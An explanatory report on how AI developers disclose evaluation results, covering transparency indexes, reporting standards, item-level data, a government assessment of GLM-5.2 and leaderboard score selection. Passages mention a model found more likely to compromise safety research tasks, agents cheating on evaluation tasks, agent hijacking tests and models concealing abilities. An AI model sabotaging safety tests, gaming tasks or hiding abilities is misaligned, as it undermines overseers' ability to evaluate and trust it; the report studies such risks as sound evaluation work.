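*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers much more than test results. It awards one point for each of 100 indicators a developer meets, on subjects from training data and energy use to risk tests and rules for customers. The average score was 37 in the first edition, in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

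The scores behind the fall of about 17 points are not directly comparable, because only nine of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition are unchanged. Of the rest, 55 are new and 36 are reworked versions of old ones. Several are harder to satisfy. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing broadly what its model can do, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

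The companies in the index also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were new, and all three scored below the average. In 2024, 14 companies prepared their own reports, which let them disclose information they had never made public. Only seven did so in 2025, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. The companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could add new information and perhaps also because secretive companies are less likely to take part.

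Nine companies appear in both editions, and seven of them lost points. The researchers give the size of the change for eight of the nine, whose scores fell by about six points on average. Without Meta (down 29) and Mistral (down 37), the average would have risen by about three points, because of gains by IBM (up 31) and Writer (up 16), a company that sells AI tools to businesses. The indicators also became stricter, so a company could have lost points while publishing as much as before.

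The clearest evidence of a decline is that some companies stopped disclosing information they used to publish. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and the carbon emissions from training, and OpenAI named its cloud provider, but neither company disclosed this information a year later. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. These examples show that some companies became more secretive, but most concern how developers build models, so they are weak evidence that developers now publish fewer test results.

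In the 2025 figures, 12 of the 13 companies published results on their model's capabilities at launch, but only four published results on its risks. Only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of how well their safeguards worked. The researchers suggest that companies withhold risk results partly because publishing them could lead to lawsuits.

A company's customers may also affect its score. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high, on average, as those that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask questions that a person using a chatbot would not. The pattern is only suggestive, because the business group has just four companies and one of them, Amazon, scored 39. One of the companies that declined to take part argued that this kind of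 transparency was inappropriate for firms focused on business customers, but the three highest scorers all fit that description.

### Why audits disagree about the same company

xAI's result depends heavily on the auditor. It scored 14 out of 100 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and Reuel and colleagues gave it zero on every topic for all three of its releases in their sample. Yet Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, ranked it among the best-documented developers, at about 80%.

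Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models with an automated system. It searches the web for documents on each item in a checklist, and three language models label the item by majority vote as detailed, only mentioned or absent. Safety tests and severe risks carry 45% of the weight. The *Transparency Index* instead gives 34 of its 100 points to data, computing power and other inputs, and xAI earned at most three of those 34.

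The auditors also looked at different models. The *Transparency Index* graded Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues included the later Grok 4.1, whose documents cover refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses. xAI may therefore have improved its documentation between the two models. The published scores don't separate any such improvement from the effect of the scoring rule.

Automation could also introduce errors. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* tested an AI agent on six companies and compared its findings with those of human searchers. Per company, the agent found information the humans had missed on an average of 13 indicators and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, which experts had to remove. But automated audits are cheap. Mamirov and colleagues spent less than $3 on all 50 models.

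Their results on individual topics are more useful than the ranking. Tests for deceptive behavior were worth four points per model, and developers lost 148 of the 200 points available (74%). They also lost 62% of the points for tests of hallucination (making things up) and 58% of those for child safety. Mamirov and colleagues also read 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% of the cards covered performance metrics, while about 65% covered safety tests, often superficially. The 13 large companies showed a similar gap between capability and safety results.

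The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' conduct as well as their disclosures. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, each deciding how much weight to give the evidence. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

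The area most relevant to evaluation releases is risk assessment, which covers whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, how hard it tries to draw them out, and whether outsiders test its models before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ there, while Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The overall grades also reflect matters such as military contracts, whistleblower protection and whether the company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, so a company could publish more test results and still see its overall grade fall. Small changes in grade also mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its average was 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

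The Future of Life Institute uses both published documents and a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies answered. The questionnaire included questions about outside testing before release and the use of models inside the company. The answers can reveal practices that no evaluation release mentions, although they are still the companies' own accounts.

### Counting releases by Chinese developers

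China Economic Review (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* that SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, had reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. For nine models, or 1.1%, the result was available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, which leaves 13 with some disclosure but no result that it could match.

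These shares depend on what counts as a release. Developers often publish a model in several sizes, with variants for chat, coding or images. If a company releases a family of 12 models and publishes a safety test of only the largest, it has covered 8% of its releases when each model is counted separately, but 100% when the family is counted as one. The 857 releases average about 95 per company, so they probably include many minor versions. Reuel and colleagues counted all sizes released together as one release and concentrated on prominent models, and had only about 30 releases from the same companies.

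Leaving out minor releases would raise the share with a safety result, though probably not enough to change the conclusion. If only 100 of the 857 releases were major, and all 31 safety results belonged to them, 31% would have a result and 9% would have one by launch. Minor versions are also arguably worth counting, because further training can change how a model behaves.

The count includes only Chinese companies, so it can't be used to compare them with American ones. The audit of social impact tests scored developers from both countries by the same rule. Chinese developers averaged 0.31 out of 3, and American developers averaged 0.72.

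Chinese companies may also have run tests they did not publish. The ChinAI newsletter's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute that released evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. Its tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but most reported results are anonymous, so customers can't tell which models they concern. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a visit to China's main AI conference, reports that the country's leading developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. A developer with that attitude has little reason to publish a result once it has satisfied the regulator.

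### Late and missing cards

Developers sometimes publish evaluations well after releasing a model, or not at all. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies in effect decided which releases needed a card, a judgment auditors also make when they choose which releases to count. Outsiders had to accept the companies' labels because the test results that might have challenged them were missing.

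In 2026, companies varied widely in which results they published. OpenAI published long system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. xAI left out results on particular tests. The Future of Life Institute found in its summer review that xAI had published no data on whether its models could do AI research, an ability that several safety frameworks treat as dangerous. Most releases from the Chinese companies had no safety results, and 22 of the 31 results that SemiAnalysis matched to a model came out after the model's launch.

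Delays can last much longer than three weeks. Reuel and colleagues found that OpenAI published results on the fairness of GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model. Information on the environmental impact of Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large took between six months and a year and a half to appear. Developers' later reports tended to be more thorough than their launch reports, so a delay may sometimes lead to better evidence. But by then many customers have already chosen a model, and at launch they could not tell whether a missing result would ever appear.

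Audits can miss these delays. Reuel and colleagues scored the latest available version of each document, so material added after launch could raise a score meant to describe what the developer had published at launch. SemiAnalysis avoided this problem by recording the date of each result.

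## Audits of whether published tests can be checked

A developer can publish a test result and still leave outsiders unable to judge it. Some auditors have asked whether published results include enough detail for readers to interpret them or for other testers to repeat them. The economic argument for voluntary disclosure depends on outsiders being able to check results, because in Grossman's model, sellers reveal everything only if buyers can check their claims.

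### What a reader needs to know about a score

Suppose a system card reports that a model answered 83 of 100 biology questions correctly. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists other factors that can change this score even when the model stays the same: the version of the benchmark, the prompts, the computing budget, and the person or program that grades the answers.

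Developers often keep training a model after the first tests, so readers also need to know whether the tested version is the one customers get. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, reports that Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. Readers need to know about safeguards too, because a model's low score may reflect its refusals to answer dangerous questions. An attacker who finds a jailbreak would then have a more capable model than the test suggested.

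Benchmarks also change. METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Costa compared the seven models with results on both the old and new versions of METR's test. When one model's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on the new one. A chart joining the two versions would therefore show progress speeding up because of the revision alone. With only seven models, the true value of the 2.3 figure could be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6.

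Elicitation can distort a score by being too strong as well as too weak. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that too much tuning can overfit to the test. It advises testers to grade every model by the same rules, but lets them vary the prompts if the goal is to find the best each model can do. Readers therefore need to know whether the tester varied the prompts and for what goal.

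A score of 83 out of 100 is also less precise than it looks. In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED gives the score a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, to allow for the different scores the model might get on other sets of similar questions. With 1,000 questions, the interval would narrow to about 81% to 85%. Few readers care only about these 100 questions, so few can ignore this source of error. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that common ways of reporting benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance.

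Even a precise score means little without a comparison. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology and chemistry scores only with those of other Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added published scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and came close on the other three. The comparison favors the model on one of the six, a virology test, because the experts had to identify every correct answer while the model only had to choose one.

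The virology test also shows how a scoring rule can hide progress. OpenAI used the easier format in its report on o3, so readers would have seen no improvement over an earlier model, o1, as both scored 59%. In the harder format, run by the test's maker, SecureBio, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended format, because it came out after the o3 report.

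A reader also needs to know what score would have changed the developer's decision. If a developer announces in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against a dangerous ability, then a result of 55% is reassuring, and more tests are needed at 65%. A developer that sets the threshold after seeing the score can always choose one that supports the conclusion it wants.

### The STREAM standard

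In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned these needs into a checklist of 28 criteria, in six groups, for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. They revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

| Group | Criteria | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What the test measures and which threat it concerns; which scores would indicate or rule out a dangerous ability; an example question and answer |
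| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions; the source and quality of the grading criteria; how people or software graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test; the elicitation methods |
| Performance | 3 | Typical or best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human participants were and how they scored, or why a human comparison was not suitable and what replaced it |
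| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion; evidence that would have changed it; predictions; time allowed for interpreting the results; disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives to others, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The three criteria on human graders don't apply when software grades the test, and the two for reports without a human baseline don't apply when the report has one.

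A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. For example, to meet the minimum on the meaning of scores, a report must say whether a result could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, it must give the specific score ranges, explain the reasons for them, and state whether the developer set them before or after running the test.

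STREAM gives credit only for information in the report itself. A developer that leaves out human scores gets no credit for them, even if they appear in the benchmark's original paper. This rule saves readers from searching other documents, but it also means that a poor score doesn't prove the missing information is secret.

STREAM, like the audits of what developers disclose, assesses how a test is reported rather than the test itself, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe.

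STREAM is voluntary, as is the broader guidance on automated benchmarks that NIST has been drafting. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026, notes that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### The reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, and all three authors then settled disagreements. They also invited each company's safety team to comment.

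No report came close to meeting the whole standard. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risks. On their best-documented tests, the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19.

The three reports did better collectively. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report partly met the criterion, and for eight, at least one fully met it. Often one developer omitted what another had included. For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labeled confidence intervals. OpenAI clearly explained how it changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions, but not how its choice of format might have affected the virology results.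 Developers could fix many of these gaps by copying one another, or by summarizing a few facts from a benchmark's original paper.

None of the reports met any of the other seven criteria, even partly. They gave no example questions and no full account of elicitation, and they didn't specify what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't state how the results would combine into a higher or lower risk rating. OpenAI set indicative thresholds internally. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have withheld elicitation details because they could help attackers or have commercial value, or may not have thought to include these items.

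All three auditors had helped write the STREAM standard, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably score some items differently. Only one analyst initially assessed the Gemini report. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the results show how developers reported tests without it, not whether it has changed their reporting.

### What 102,000 published results leave out

Reading reports by hand limits an audit to a few documents. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead combines existing databases into a public tool covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organizations. The tool traces each score to a specific test. For example, it traces a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 "on MATH" to MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family.

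In this audit, an entry is one model's score on one measure from one benchmark. Of 50,461 entries, 96.5% lacked at least one of the settings required to repeat the test. Except in tests of agents, the audit required only the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and the maximum output length. For tests of agents, it also required details such as the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent, and every entry for those tests lacked both.

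The databases held results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 combinations of a model and a benchmark. On average, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings, compared with 0.0% for the developers' entries.

These percentages describe the databases, which may omit details from the original documents. Many results come from leaderboards and testing software, so the tool could miss a temperature setting that a developer published in a system card. The difference between developers and outsiders may partly come from how their results reach the databases. The tool's website, EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, therefore treats an empty field as a claim nobody made rather than an error. Still, someone comparing models on a leaderboard faces the same gaps, even if a system card contains the missing details. Even a complete entry may not be enough to repeat a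 test exactly, because the audit doesn't check for details such as the hardware.

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. Costa found a related problem in a small sample of evidence used in AI forecasting, where 52 of 71 quantitative findings (73.2%) came from one METR program. Those 52 findings cover many models but share tasks and methods, so an error in the method could affect all of them.

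When different organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). This threshold does not account for random variation, so chance probably explains some of the disagreements, especially on small benchmarks, but not most of them. Suppose a model always gets 60 questions right on a 100-question test, always gets 10 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 30. Two runs with identical settings would differ by more than five percentage points roughly 15% of the time. With 1,000 questions in the same proportions, they would almost never differ by that much.

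Reuel, Chim and colleagues also report that only 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporter had scores that far apart, but many of those pairs may have no measure in common to compare. The 51.9% figure applies to a small set of results that several organizations chose to report, so it can't be used to estimate how many other scores an outsider would fail to reproduce.

### Simula's analysis of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

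More documentation doesn't necessarily make a test repeatable. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, is 319 pages long, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others on large computing budgets or settings that the public interface doesn't offer. Customers may not get the same performance. The scores may still be accurate, and a large computing budget can be the right way to find the limits of a model's abilities.

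Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It credits Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, meaning that a model has trained on the test questions. However, it also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data.

Simula's strongest criticism was that the card played down bad news. UK AISI found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test its behavior. The ratio alone doesn't show how common the behavior is. The model was also worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling self-harm risks. Anthropic reported all of this, but Simula thought it did so quietly and under a reassuring headline. Simula noted comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation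 for GPT-5.5.

Anthropic had also added a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. An outsider who tested the public model on those tasks could have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a limit of the model. Anthropic later changed this, and the change log in its revised card, *Claude Fable 5*, describes a new safeguard for work on developing frontier language models, which makes the system fall back to one of the company's Opus models.

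### What item-level data add

Even with full documentation, total scores may not show whether one model is better than another. Suppose models A and B take the same 100-question test, and A answers 72 questions correctly while B answers 78. With only the totals, a reader has to treat the scores as if they came from separate samples. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 100 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 100) ≈ 0.061.

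Dividing the gap of 0.06 by this gives z ≈ 1. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about a third of the time, so it could easily be noise.

Results on each question allow a sharper test. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't help to separate them. Only the disagreements matter, and if the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favor A as B. Suppose B solved everything that A did plus six more. The chance that six disagreements would all favor the same model is

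2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03.

This calculation is called an exact McNemar test. The same totals are consistent with very different results:

| Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0 | 6 | 22 | 0.03 |
| 62 | 10 | 16 | 12 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 22 | 28 | 0 | 0.48 |

The p-value is the chance that two equally good models would split their disagreements at least this unevenly. The first row is fairly good evidence that B is better. In the last row the models have different strengths, and a customer might want to know which questions each one can answer.

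Item-level data can also show that a gap between two scores is too small to support a conclusion. ISED Canada gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 out of 100. Even if the second model solved every item the first did plus four more, the p-value would be 0.125.

B's advantage in the first row of the table comes from six questions. If the answer key were wrong for one of them, five would remain and the p-value would rise to about 0.06. Someone has to look at the questions to rule that out.

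*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that testers should by default publish each question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score in a standard format, where law and ethics allow. Testers already generate this information and routinely discard it after calculating the total score. The paper comes with OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions, meant to show that the proposal is practical.

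Researchers can use the collection to find suspect questions. Models that do well on the rest of a test should usually do better on each question than models that do poorly. In MMLU, a benchmark that spans many academic subjects, the correlation between models' results on one question and their scores on the rest of the test was 0.84. For two other questions it was near zero or negative, and some stronger models did worse than weaker ones. The cause could be a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording, but the correlation alone doesn't show which.

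A second analysis found a problem with an entire test, Task 15 of the bAbI benchmark, which is meant to measure basic deduction. For example, the model is given that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and must answer what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right, and the groups closely matched the correct answers. One group contained all 240 questions whose answer was "sheep", and another contained nearly all of those whose answer was "wolf". A model's score therefore depended partly on which animal it tended to name, which could not be seen from the total scores.

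For an AI agent, the equivalent record is a transcript of what it did during each task. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used AI tools to search transcripts for cheating, which can earn a model credit for a task it didn't properly solve. NIST also recommends closing loopholes in the tasks and giving models clear rules.

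### Reasons to withhold test questions

Developers already remove details that could help an attacker. For a test about making weapons, those details can include the questions and answers. ISED Canada recommends withholding such material from the public but describing how the testers created and validated it.

Publishing a test can also spoil it, because its questions may end up in the training data of later models. ISED Canada adds that developers could use published questions to generate similar ones for training. It concludes that testers would need to withhold a large share of the questions, since withholding a few would not help much.

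Neither problem prevents developers from publishing item-level scores. The paired test above needs only a list of which questions each model got right, and the questions can have random labels. Such a list would let readers compare models and spot questions with odd patterns of results without revealing the questions' content. Readers would still be unable to check whether the questions were relevant or the answers correct.

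A redacted example question would help readers judge a test's relevance. The Claude 4 report included a private 33-question test of knowledge about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues could not tell whether it required factual recall or planning, or whether the answers had to be brief or technical. STREAM accepts an example with the pathogen and other sensitive details removed, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. Publishing one example also poses little risk of contamination. But it would not make up for the small number of questions. If a model answered about half of the 33 correctly, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 34% to 66%.

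*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* also argues that secrecy makes contamination harder to detect. Developers can remove test questions from their training data if they know what the questions are, and outsiders can use the models' responses to investigate suspicious scores. This argument works best for benchmarks that are already public, and it depends on developers wanting to avoid contamination. For newer tests, the proposal allows testers to keep some questions secret, give access only to verified researchers, or publish after a delay. The paper acknowledges that preparing and maintaining the data takes work, although testers would not have to run the models again.

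Trusted outsiders can review information that the public can't see. STREAM gives credit for withheld details if the developer's report confirms that an independent body received them and includes a statement from that body. Reed and colleagues suggest the same approach for elicitation methods, where an outsider would confirm that the developer followed good practice. Outsiders can also hold the test questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government program that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that process both images and text.

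Readers who have to trust a reviewer need to know what the reviewer examined. A statement that an institute "reviewed the evaluation" could mean that its staff read every question and transcript, or only a summary. Readers also need to know whether the reviewer depends on the developer for money or access. ISED Canada asks evaluators to disclose such relationships.

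## Comparing developers' results with outside tests

On June 16, 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center within NIST, then ran its own tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares CAISI's results with the developer's claims.

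| Subject | Z.ai's account | CAISI's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | The strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks, roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Probably the strongest open-weight model, but well below the older Claude Opus 4.6 on a private programming test |
| Hacking ability | No benchmark results | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, and weaker than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 |
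| Resistance to agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection | No benchmark results | No publicly known attack worked; probably more robust than other open-weight models |
| Safeguards against misuse | No benchmark results | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit; answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models |

CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as about equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

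Z.ai published nothing about its model's security, neither the strengths nor the weaknesses. It may never have tested the model's resistance to hijacking. That resistance is a selling point for a model that reads customers' email, so fear of embarrassment doesn't explain the omission.

### Why the two accounts differ

CAISI had no trouble reproducing Z.ai's scores where it tried. It repeated two of the developer's tests, on graduate-level science and competition mathematics, and got matching results, which also suggested that its own copy of the model was working properly. The disagreement is mostly about which tests to count. These are some of CAISI's scores, in percent, with standard errors:

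| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private): rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public): fixing reported software problems | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (public): graduate-level science | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |

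GLM-5.2 matches Claude Opus 4.8 on the science test but trails it by 19 points on PortBench, about three standard errors of the difference. The two American models also rank differently across benchmarks, with GPT-5.5 far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on PortBench but behind it on SWE-Bench Verified. Whether one model ranks "between" two others therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

CAISI built PortBench and kept it private, so no developer could have trained on it. The figures don't establish that GLM-5.2 does worse there because it had seen the public tests. Comparing the odds of success is fairer when some scores are close to the maximum, and Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both programming tests.

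CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight coding model, but it counted hacking tasks as coding, and GLM-5.2's lead in this table of scores comes mainly from those tasks. On both programming tests, the difference between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is well within the margin of error.

To get one overall rating, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that

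chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks and rescaled it so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, one rated 400 points higher has a 91% chance. The method can combine easy and hard tests sensibly, but it treats ability as a single quantity. A model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking gets one number, which would change with a different mix of tests. The formula also treats every question as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones, but the faulty MMLU questions described earlier were worse at this.

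Test conditions also affect scores. Z.ai compared its model with Claude at similar consumption of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. CAISI instead capped what each model could use on a task. It noted that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, software and budgets. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt.

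The treatment of safeguards makes the largest practical difference. For the ability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but the public can't use those versions, so the gap in hacking ability between GLM-5.2 and what an ordinary customer can get from an American company is probably smaller than the scores suggest. For the refusal tests, CAISI switched the safeguards back on and ran GLM-5.2 without added filters, as a person who downloaded it would. CAISI didn't test Z.ai's own online service, where customers might see different behavior.

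### CAISI's own choices and national interest

Outside testers can have their own interests. When the Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name in June 2025, it told the center to assess American and "adversary" AI systems and to help ensure US dominance of international AI standards. The center's charts sort models by country. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek a political attack presented as science. Much of CAISI's work on American models stays private, so readers can't check whether it judges them as severely as it judged DeepSeek.

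The GLM-5.2 assessment only partly fits that criticism. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and reported some results favorable to the company. It also warned that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so its refusal tests understate how easily people could misuse one. Because the model is public, Z.ai or anyone else can rerun the public benchmarks, but not PortBench or the private hijacking and safeguard tests, which support several of the less favorable findings.

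Some of those findings rest on few cases. The model refused none of the ten exploit tasks, but a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of ten about 6% of the time. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. CAISI did not explain the terms on which American companies gave it versions of their models without the outer safeguards, which readers would want to know. The cover is dated July 8, but the text cites a market value from July 17, so CAISI must have changed the document after that first date.

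### Publishing the best of many attempts

Z.ai chose which tests to report. A developer can also run the same test on many versions of a model and report only the best score. The best-known case involves Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The votes produce ratings on a scale like the one used in chess.

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had a rating of 1417, which put it second on a leaderboard where users compare models' answers and vote. Meta disclosed in a note in the announcement that the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, and it released a different version to the public. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They revised their rules, published more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers users had compared,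 and added the released version, which ranked 32nd.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before the launch. Large developers could test many versions and publish only the scores they liked. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer with models on the same leaderboard, so they had a stake, but the statistical problem they described is real.

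Suppose a developer tests ten variants that are all equally good, with a true rating of 1400, and that each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. Some variants will score above 1400 and some below, purely by luck. The developer publishes the highest. Let Φ(z) be the chance that a normally distributed measurement falls less than z standard errors above its true value. The chance that all ten ratings fall below 1400 + x is Φ(x/10)¹⁰, and the typical (median) best score is the point where this equals one half:

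Φ(x/10) = 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.933, so x ≈ 15.

The published rating would be about 1415, although the developer has made no progress at all. The average gain grows with the number of variants, but ever more slowly:

| Equally good variants tested | Average gain from publishing the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 11.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | about 20 points |

A 15-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons, a difference few users would notice. It can still change a model's rank, because many models have similar ratings. When Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, the copies' ratings ended up 17 points apart, with four other models between them.

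If the variants differ in quality, testing them and releasing the one that scores highest is ordinary product development. That variant's score is still too high on average, because the developer chose it for a score that was partly luck. An outsider who retests it should expect a lower score, even if the developer reported every number correctly.

Fresh data solves the problem. A standard error of 10 points corresponds to roughly 1,200 votes against equally strong opponents. If a model starts with 1,200 votes and a 15-point advantage from luck, and then gets 10,800 new votes, the advantage shrinks to 1.5 points. The leaderboard's operators made a similar argument in reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and they continued to allow private tests. But later votes don't help readers who see the first week's ranking, and a benchmark score in a system card receives no new votes. For such a score,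 the developer would have to disclose how many variants it tried, or choose the winner on one set of questions and report its score on another. CAISI did the latter in its hijacking test, picking the most effective of 31 known attacks for each model on one set of scenarios and measuring the success rate on another.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

CAISI could download GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai. For a closed model, the company holds much of the evidence about danger and decides what to show outsiders.

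Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. One of the argument's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Another is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is "very unlikely". Others concern safeguards that would limit the harm if a model did misbehave.

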